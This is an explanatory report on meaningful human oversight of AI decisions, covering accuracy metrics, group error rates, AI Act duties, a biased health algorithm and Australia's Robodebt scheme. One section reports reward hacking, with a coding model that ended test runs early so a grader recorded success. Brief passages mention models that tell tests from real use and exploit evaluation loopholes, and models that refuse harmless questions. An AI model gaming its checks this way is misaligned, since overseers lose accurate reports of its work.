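# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions: accuracy, safety, value alignment and the ability to contest automated outputs

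## What human oversight of AI decisions means

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system, check its outputs and step in when something goes wrong. It matters most when the system's decisions affect people's lives, such as when a bank refuses a loan or an employer's screening software rejects an applicant. Many laws and policies now require it for such uses, and organisations often point to it when critics ask what happens if the system is wrong. People disagree about how much protection it provides.

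In a hypothetical but realistic case, a public agency that pays welfare benefits uses a software system to examine 100,000 claims a year. For each claim, the system recommends stopping or continuing the payment. A caseworker sees the recommendation and formally makes the decision. The recommendation is the system's *output*, a word that also covers scores, finished decisions and, for some systems, actions. A caseworker *overrides* the output by replacing it with a different decision.

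### Automated decisions and decision support

On paper, the agency uses *decision support*, in which the system recommends and a person decides. In an *automated decision*, technology produces the outcome without any human meaningfully weighing it. This distinction is easy to write into a procurement document but difficult to maintain in daily work. A caseworker who clicks "accept" on every recommendation as it appears can formally decide thousands of claims without weighing any of them.

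*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a police example. In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because an officer who weighs a case carefully and agrees with the software also "follows" it, and the EDPS relies on observers' accounts, with no count of the scores that officers examined and rejected. Its practical advice is sound even without the Durham case. Where staff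 rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards accordingly.

### The people involved

Four parties are involved in such a process, and each sees a different part of it. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines two of them. The *provider* develops the system, or commissions it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. Suppose the benefits agency bought its system from a software company. The company, as provider, knows what data it used for training and how the system performed in tests, and it can retrain or redesign the product. It also writes the instructions for use, which explain what the system is for and how to use it properly. It normally never sees an individual claimant's file. The agency, as deployer, knows its caseload,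 its staff and, if it keeps good records, how its decisions turn out. It can restrict the system to certain kinds of claim or switch it off, but it depends largely on what the company discloses to understand how the system works.

The *reviewer* is the person assigned to check outputs, who can accept or change them. In the agency this is the caseworker, who can open the file, telephone the claimant and notice that the system has confused two people with the same name. The caseworker cannot tell from a single file whether the same error has affected hundreds of others. The *affected person* is the claimant, who knows the circumstances of the claim best but is often the person least informed about the process. The EDPS points out that people are not always aware that an automated system played a part in a decision about them. A claimant can supply missing facts and object to the result, but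 only if someone explains that there is a result they can contest.

The term "operator" causes confusion because the AI Act uses it for companies in the supply chain, including providers and deployers, while the EDPS uses it for the person overseeing the system.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The activity is deliberate in that somebody has to assign the job to particular people, train them and fit the work into the organisation. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool may also correct its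 outputs and report recurring mistakes to others who can change it.

Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The benefits agency therefore cannot prove that its oversight is effective by listing its caseworkers. The definition does not specify how large a reduction is sufficient or who decides, and much of the political argument is about these two questions.

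In this framework, effective oversight can mean three things, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the system might pass a claim to a caseworker when income records contradict what the claimant declared. The caseworker must understand the situation well enough to take charge of it safely. The EDPS uses almost the same example and warns that a system may continue with a case it cannot handle unless its designers have built in a handover mechanism.

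*Error detection* is harder for the caseworker because the system gives no warning and presents a wrong recommendation in the same format as a right one. The caseworker has to notice that something is wrong and then decide whether to override the recommendation. Success depends on whether the screen shows enough to reveal the error, whether the caseworker can spot it, and whether the available remedies work.

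*Synergy* is the level at which the person and the system together perform better than either would alone. It requires *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. A reviewer can catch the system's errors but also adds a new one each time they override a correct recommendation. An agency could manage handovers competently and still do worse on ordinary claims than its software would alone.

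Human oversight can mean that a person approves each AI output before it takes effect, as when a caseworker approves claims one at a time. An agency can also let outputs take effect automatically while staff supervise the system and step in when something looks wrong. Specialists often call the approver a human "in the loop" and the supervisor a human "on the loop". Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs work at several levels. Real-time oversight catches individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer responds to patients' reports by ordering that a model be retrained.

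Some faults are visible only across many cases. For example, each decision to stop a self-employed claimant's payments may look defensible in its own file, while a year of records shows that the system stops payments to self-employed claimants far more often than to others with the same entitlement. Supervision is also harder to avoid with AI agents, which carry out a task through many actions of their own, such as using software tools. Where several agents interact, Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee them in real time.

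*Contestation* is the process by which an affected person challenges a decision and seeks to have it changed. It begins with the claimant rather than the agency, usually after the decision, and can bring in facts that the agency never had. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, takes up this point and adds that the person under assessment matters as well as the reviewer. That person needs notice that AI played a part, reasons, a way to challenge the decision and some form of redress. An agency might employ excellent reviewers but never tell claimants that they can object, or run a generous appeals office but leave claimants to find the errors in a system that nobody checks.

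### Where the idea came from

Both ideas are older than modern AI. The final text of France's first data protection law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), passed in December 1977 and became law the following month. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of them. Administrations and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were used against them.

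Few countries followed until the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it rested solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) traces the provision to the French law and describes two fears the European Commission had when it proposed the rule. The first was that powerful institutions might judge people by their "data shadow" alone and leave them no influence over the outcome. The second was that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective, and so abdicate their responsibility.

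Bygrave saw that a very strict reading of the word "solely" would leave the rule covering almost nothing, because people write the programs. Bygrave instead reads the rule as covering a decision formally made by a person if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official. On that reading, a caseworker who clicks "accept" all day without assessing the results would be issuing automated decisions. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) kept the right in its Article 22 and attached safeguards that include human intervention and contestation. Article 14 of the AI Act will require, from December 2027 at the earliest, that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems.

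The principle of "meaningful human control" arose separately, in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 and others called for humans, not computers, to remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. It remains vague and contested among lawyers, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

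In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what meaningful human control requires. They argue that a human's presence is not enough, since a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence what matters. Drawing on philosophical work about free will and moral responsibility, they propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

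*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The response has to be robust, meaning that the system would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. One example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results, but was found to be relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A benefits system might likewise learn that late forms went along with fraud in past records, and recommend stopping payments to a claimant whose form was late because she was in hospital.

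*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A software company's engineers and a benefits agency's managers could easily divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

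These conditions can be met without a human decision at the last moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insisted that a human operator must initiate each attack. Roorda held that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures achieve it, because commanders may not understand the machines well enough. A benefits agency faces a similar choice, with lower stakes, between having staff approve each claim and having them supervise the system as a whole.

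Control does not guarantee good conduct either. To gain an advantage, a commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. On this account, the weapon is under meaningful human control, but the attack is still unlawful.

### Accuracy, safety and value alignment

What the system ought to achieve is therefore a separate question with several parts. *Accuracy* is how often outputs match the correct answer, overall and for particular groups or kinds of case. In the benefits agency, a recommendation to stop a payment is accurate if the claimant is not entitled to the money.

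*Safety* means avoiding serious harm, including in rare or hostile conditions. If a fault in one data feed cut off thousands of households overnight, that would be a safety failure, even if the system had performed well all year.

*Value alignment* is how well a system's objectives match what the law requires, or what the public or the people concerned want. A system that an agency has tuned to reduce spending is poorly aligned if the law requires the agency to pay everyone who qualifies.

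There is disagreement over whether organisations must improve the accuracy, safety and value alignment of AI decision systems together. The argument for doing so is that progress on one can leave a failure in another untouched or even hide it. For example, a system that predicts past decisions very accurately will repeat any unlawful practice in those decisions. However, an agency with a limited budget may have good reason to fix its worst defect first and rely on its reviewers for the rest.

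The other claim is that people need practical ways to understand and challenge outputs even when systems become more reliable. The Commission justified its 1990 proposal, the forerunner of Article 15, partly by people's interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. A claimant has that interest however often the system is right about other people. Sceptics can object that each appeal costs money that might prevent more errors if the agency spent it on the system, and that a human who reopens a correct decision may get it wrong.

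## Accuracy and safety: how reliability is measured and where averages mislead

To choose between spending on the system and spending on appeals, the benefits agency has to know how often the system is wrong, and for which claimants. Its supplier will usually quote an accuracy figure. To calculate it, the supplier runs the system on claims whose correct outcome it already knows, then divides the number of correct recommendations by the total.

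### How one figure hides two kinds of error

Suppose that 2% of the agency's 100,000 claims a year are wrongful, meaning that the claimant is not entitled to the money. The system "flags" a claim when it recommends stopping the payment. It flags 90% of the wrongful claims and 5% of the legitimate ones. Statisticians call a table of the four possible results a *confusion matrix*:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
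|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 1,800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Legitimate claims | 4,900 (false positives) | 93,100 (true negatives) | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The system is right about 94,900 claims, so its accuracy is 94.9%. But 4,900 of its 6,700 flags, or 73%, fall on people who are entitled to the money. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all claims that are wrongful, is low. Legitimate claims outnumber wrongful ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the legitimate claims is more than 90% of the wrongful ones. If 20% of claims were wrongful, the same system would be 94% accurate, but only 18% of its flags would be mistaken. At the agency's actual base rate, a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate without catching any wrongful claims.

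A caseworker can easily mistake "catches 90% of wrongful claims" for "a flagged claim is 90% likely to be wrongful", when the true likelihood here is 27%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the correct answers. An agency normally investigates only the claims its system flags, so the 200 missed claims never appear in its records. To estimate their number, it would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. Answer keys can also be wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the standard test because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the key. The agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Caseworkers' past decisions can contain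 errors too, so an agency that uses them as its answer key may also mismeasure accuracy.

### Thresholds and stated confidence

Most systems of this kind score each claim and flag those above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold flags fewer legitimate claims but misses more wrongful ones. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70% of wrongful claims and 1% of legitimate ones. Accuracy rises to 98.4% and the number of legitimate claimants flagged falls from 4,900 to 980, but the system misses 600 wrongful claims instead of 200, which is one more missed for about every ten legitimate claimants spared.

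Whether that trade-off is justified depends on how much harm each error does. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it counts an overpayment and a household left without income as one error each. Someone has to decide how many mistaken flags are as bad as one missed claim. If the agency keeps the supplier's default threshold, it effectively leaves that decision to the supplier.

A score can also look like a probability without being one. A system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives each of a set of claims a 30% chance of being wrongful, about 30% of them will be. To measure calibration in AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was, grouped the tasks into bands by confidence, and compared each band's average confidence with its success rate. The calibration error is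 the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each band.

A reviewer needs more than good calibration. At the agency, a system that gave every claim a 2% chance of being wrongful would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a caseworker tell one claim from another. The caseworker also needs scores with good *discrimination*, which here means the ability to separate one kind of case from another, not unfair treatment. For the agents, the researchers compared every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher stated confidence, which would be 50% of the time with guesswork.

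Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This is a problem for an agency that wants its system to hand doubtful claims to a caseworker, because the system may state the right amount of uncertainty overall but attach it to the wrong claims.

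### When the average improves and a group does worse

An average can also conceal large differences between groups. Suppose 9,800 of the agency's 98,000 legitimate claimants are self-employed, and the system wrongly flags 20% of them (1,960 people) but only one in thirty of the others (2,940 people). The total is still 4,900 false positives, and the overall rate is still 5%.

Now the supplier issues an update. The false positive rate falls to 2% for most claimants but rises to 25% for the self-employed, perhaps because the new version relies more on regular payslips. It wrongly flags 490 more self-employed people than before, but overall accuracy rises from 94.9% to 95.6%, so the update looks like a success unless errors are counted separately for each group.

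Police face recognition is a real example, although the accounts of it are second-hand. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm British forces use to search for suspects in stored images wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, reports that the highest false positive rate in research behind a London police pilot was 9.9%, for Black women. Such rates depend on the threshold, so the figure does not apply to other systems or settings.

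Even when error rates are equal, flags can be wrong more often for one group than for another. If 8% of claims in one group and 2% in another were wrongful, a system that caught 90% of wrongful claims and flagged 5% of legitimate ones in both groups would be mistaken in 39% of its flags for the first group and 73% for the second. An agency that wants flags to be equally likely to be correct for everybody would have to accept different error rates, and someone would have to justify those rates to the claimants they disadvantaged.

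### Rare failures, changed conditions and hostile inputs

Error rates, even when reported for every group, don't show how bad the worst errors are. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured safety separately. They took the probability that an agent breaks a rule, such as by making an unauthorised change to a booking, multiplied it by the average severity of the breaches and subtracted the result from one. They left this score out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. In the airline tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Serious breaches were rare, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind.

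However, small tests cannot establish that severe failures are rare enough. Each agent attempted 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 attempts. If an agent had no serious failures in those attempts, its true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 2.3%, even assuming the attempts were independent. At the agency's volume, that would be about 2,300 claims a year. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

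Conditions can also change after the test, and engineers call the resulting loss of performance *drift*. Suppose that the agency's wrongful claims fall by half, to 1% of the total, because a new form prevents honest mistakes. Accuracy barely changes, at just under 95%, so monitoring it alone would not reveal that the share of flags that fall on legitimate claimants had risen from 73% to 85%. In their hospital example, Gaube and colleagues assign clinical safety officers to watch for drift.

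Drawing on the methods engineers apply to other machinery, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) take a stricter view in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence stops being valid when the model, its data or its tools change. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no single component has obviously failed. A benefits system could go wrong in the same way if one database still held the old entitlement rules after they changed.

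Accuracy on ordinary claims does not indicate how a system will handle hostile inputs, because attackers look for the cases in which it fails. A fraud ring might submit slightly different claims until it learned which answers avoid a flag. It might also corrupt the records that the supplier uses for training. Pan and colleagues cite research in which attackers used only queries to plant material in an AI agent's memory that could steer its later actions.

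### Asking the same question more than once

An accuracy figure normally rests on one attempt at each case. That was adequate for older software, which gave the same output every time, but systems built on large language models can give different answers to the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Humanity's First Exam*. They assembled 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

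The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. From the six attempts, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four variants four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Gaps between models were also wider. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure, though a few of those points came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

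The study's error rates are higher than ordinary questions would produce, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. Requiring sixteen correct answers in a row is also a harsh standard, since a claimant needs only one correct answer.

The pattern of errors may be more informative than the headline gap. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was right 96.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got all sixteen tries at a question right only about 59% of the time. The actual figure was 85.8%, because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt and half from questions it sometimes got right.

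Consistent and erratic errors call for different treatment. Testers can find a question that a system always gets wrong, and the agency can route similar claims to a caseworker. This is why Rabanser and colleagues gave an agent full marks for consistency on a task if it always succeeded or always failed, but only 0.04 out of 1 if it succeeded three times in five. Until somebody finds the fault, however, a consistent error affects the same kind of claimant every time. An erratic error spreads the harm more widely, but two people with identical circumstances can get different results, which is hard for a public agency to defend.

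All 15 models in the agent study did poorly on this measure of consistency, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever the supplier allowed it. The agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording. In a benefits office, the outcome could then depend on how a claimant phrased a request.

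People are not necessarily more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* includes a human comparison in which people without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three in four people could solve. The researchers did not ask them to repeat the questions sixteen times, but if their errors were independent at that rate, they would have given sixteen correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. Professional judgement varies too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on the UK's MRCP clinical examinations for doctors, in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in twenty-five pass or fail results. An agency that finds its software erratic should give the same files to several caseworkers before concluding that they would do better.

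### Whether more capable models will solve the problem

Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some people argue that separate work on reliability is unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues concede that this is true at the limit, since a system that is always right is also consistent and makes no errors for any group, but they say current agents are far from that point.

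Newer evidence is more encouraging. The agent study ends with models from mid-2026, while Kelly and colleagues tested their successors. The rate of sixteen correct answers rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and from 83.4% to 92.4% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These are large improvements for single updates, though they were measured on short questions rather than the longer tasks that agents perform.

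Progress is uneven, however. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 on visual ones. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest areas, though it was among the easiest for people. An agency that receives scanned letters and handwritten forms should test how well a model reads them, even if the model is good at mathematics.

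Better models also do not change the base rate. If a future system caught 99% of the agency's wrongful claims and flagged only 0.5% of legitimate ones, its accuracy would be 99.5%, and it would wrongly flag 490 people a year instead of 4,900. That would be an enormous improvement, and delaying such a system because it is imperfect would be perverse. But one flag in five would still be a mistake, and a caseworker who had come to trust the system would have little reason to expect it. A better model also cannot determine how many wrongful claims must be caught to justify one mistaken flag, or supply facts missing from the file.

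Greater capability can even make the remaining faults harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An agency could then buy a system because of test results that do not reflect how it behaves in real use.

### What the AI Act asks of providers

The AI Act will turn several of these concerns into duties for providers once its rules for high-risk systems apply. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 9*, a provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take account of data from the system's actual use. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must set metrics and "probabilistic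 thresholds" and then test the system against them. This order stops the provider from choosing whichever measure looks best after seeing the results. The provider must also consider likely harm to children and other vulnerable groups.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, and guard against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data for later decisions. The benefits system would create such a loop if it learned only from the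 claims it had flagged.

The article sets no minimum level and does not say which metrics a provider must use. Based on its wording alone, a supplier could declare 94.9% accuracy without disclosing the 4,900 mistaken flags. Before signing a contract, the agency should therefore ask for the full confusion matrix for each main group of claimants, at the threshold it intends to use.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into practical questions. They found that a provider who builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is responsible for meeting the requirements,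 but may be unable to get the technical information needed to show that the tool meets them. The employer who uses the tool then has even less information.

Technical standards should eventually fill in much of the detail, but how they are developed is in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for a more open process.

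Standards can specify how to measure a false positive rate, but Article 9 also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and no measurement can decide what is acceptable. The article also requires providers to consider how the steps they take to meet different requirements affect one another. In the benefits system, a stricter check against forged documents might improve security but also reject more genuine letters from claimants with old or damaged papers. A provider who tested security and accuracy separately could easily miss this effect.

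## Value alignment: when a system accurately does the wrong thing

A system can score very well on an accuracy test and still decide badly if the test's answer key is wrong or records something other than what the organisation cares about. The system may predict a poor substitute for what matters, apply an unlawful or unjust rule, or have been trained in a way that rewarded high scores instead of the intended result.

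### Predicting cost instead of need

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and closer attention. Databases don't record need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sick people tend to cost more, and billing data is plentiful.

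In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Because the scores were based on predicted costs, they understated how ill Black patients were. Selecting patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

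The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

The original algorithm predicted cost, which would have suited an insurer setting next year's budget. The fault lay in using that forecast to ration care. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes this step, in which need "becomes a predicted cost", as a value judgement that is easily mistaken for a technical one. Counts of diagnosed illnesses are a better target, but they miss people who rarely see a doctor, so they can understate need in the same groups.

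### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme came about, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of rigid "business rules" that could take only predefined actions. The system did not learn from data.

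Australian law set each welfare payment by what the person earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when their income was low. The tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The Robodebt scheme spread each total evenly over the period and recalculated past payments as if the person had earned the average every fortnight.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides in Deanna Amato's lawsuit accepted, shows how the welfare department calculated her alleged debt. Amato worked at a café during the tax year from July 2011 to June 2012, began full-time study in February and claimed a student payment from March. The department divided her annual earnings of A$24,811 by 366 days to get A$67.79 a day, then multiplied by 14 to get A$949.05 a fortnight. It used that figure in place of the income she had declared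 for each fortnight from 21 March to 26 June 2012. It then worked out what a student earning A$949.05 a fortnight would have received, and claimed back the difference.

The sums were correct, but they moved wages from the months when she had worked full-time into the months when she was studying. The department's view of what she owed changed twice:

| Date | Basis of the calculation | Alleged overpayment |
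|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Averaged income | $2,924.28 |
| March 2019 | Averaged income, after staff corrected the start date | $2,504.42 |
| August 2019 | Records from her employer and bank | $1.48 |

The last calculation also showed that the department had underpaid her by $482.83 in one fortnight and $3.81 in another. By then the department had added a penalty, sent letters to an address she had left in 2014 and taken her $1,709.87 tax refund. She learned of the debt from her accountant. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. Neither an average nor her failure to answer letters could prove what she had earned in a given fortnight.

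Her irregular income was typical. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the Commission and summarised the results for Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a full year ranged from under 3% for those on youth payments to 5–10% for those on parenting payments.

Robodebt reached its scale by taking people out of the process. Previously, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and asked employers for details if necessary. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips five years old. The Commission found that officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots had already shown that only about 40%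 of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government promised refunds and paid $112 million to settle a class action. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million. It includes compensation for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt claim had contributed to that death.

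Human checks would certainly have slowed this down, but they would not necessarily have prevented it. Amato's debt dates from a later version of the scheme, in which a compliance officer handled her case, checked her records and telephoned twice. Under the department's instructions, staff then had to treat averaged income as accurate enough to establish a debt, and could not rely on the income she had originally declared unless they could verify it in conversation with her.

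From the early 1990s until 2020, the Australian department used "income apportionment", which spread earnings from individual payslips across days and fortnights that people had not necessarily worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that this method was also unlawful and affected 5.3 million debts. Having people's own payslips on file did not help because the rule for reading them was wrong. The correct rule was hard to settle. In 2026 the High Court was still deciding how to treat payslips that do not show which days someone worked, as TheLawyerMag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* reports.

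As early as late 2014, government lawyers advised that Robodebt's use of averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change. In *Debt by design*, Whiteford (2021) therefore places the fault in the policy itself, not in its implementation. It is less clear how much officials knew. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, but the Commission, which obtained many documents the court had not seen, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis.

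### Training that rewards the score

A system can learn a bad rule that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. If a shortcut earns the same score as doing the task as intended, training strengthens the shortcut too. Researchers call this *reward gaming* or *reward hacking*.

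*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, documents a clear case at OpenAI. The company was training a model to write software, and the grader ran a set of tests on each program. The model found a flaw that let it end the run before all the tests were done, and the grader still recorded a success. The trick worked on many problems, so it became more common during training until the developers noticed and fixed the flaw.

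A benefits agency could create the same incentive without writing any code. If it rewarded a system for closing cases that nobody appealed, the system might learn to write letters that discourage appeals. The closure figures would improve, and claimants with good grounds to appeal would lose money.

### Why the answer key hides the fault

Suppose that the benefits agency's caseworkers have for years stopped payments to 1,000 claimants a year for being in hospital, although the law says such claimants should be paid. The agency tests two systems against past decisions, which it treats as correct. The systems differ only in how they treat these claimants. One has learned the caseworkers' practice and the other follows the law. On 100,000 claims, the unlawful system scores one percentage point higher. If the agency bought the system with the higher score, it would buy the one that breaks the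 law, and testing on more past decisions of the same kind would only make it more confident in that choice.

Similarly, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in 2017 and reported many technical problems. But the Ombudsman was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", which was the averaged income. Whiteford notes that the department had not modelled how often it was recovering too much.

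These can all be considered accuracy failures, because misalignment shows up as ordinary error once outputs are compared with the right measure. If officials had compared a few hundred Robodebt calculations with real payslips, the errors would have been obvious, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health algorithm by measuring illness directly. But choosing the right measure means deciding what the system is for, and an accuracy figure based on the old measure gives no reason to look for another. An organisation needs evidence from outside the system's own records, such as payslips, clinical measurements or a lawyer's reading of the statute. For reward gaming, it also needs people to inspect how the model obtained its score.

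### Who decides which values count

With Robodebt, the value judgement belonged to Parliament, not the department. Parliament had already decided that support should depend on each fortnight's income, and only Parliament could change that. Putting averaging into software avoided a debate over amending the law. The Commission observes that an amendment would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, going back years, and would have met public opposition.

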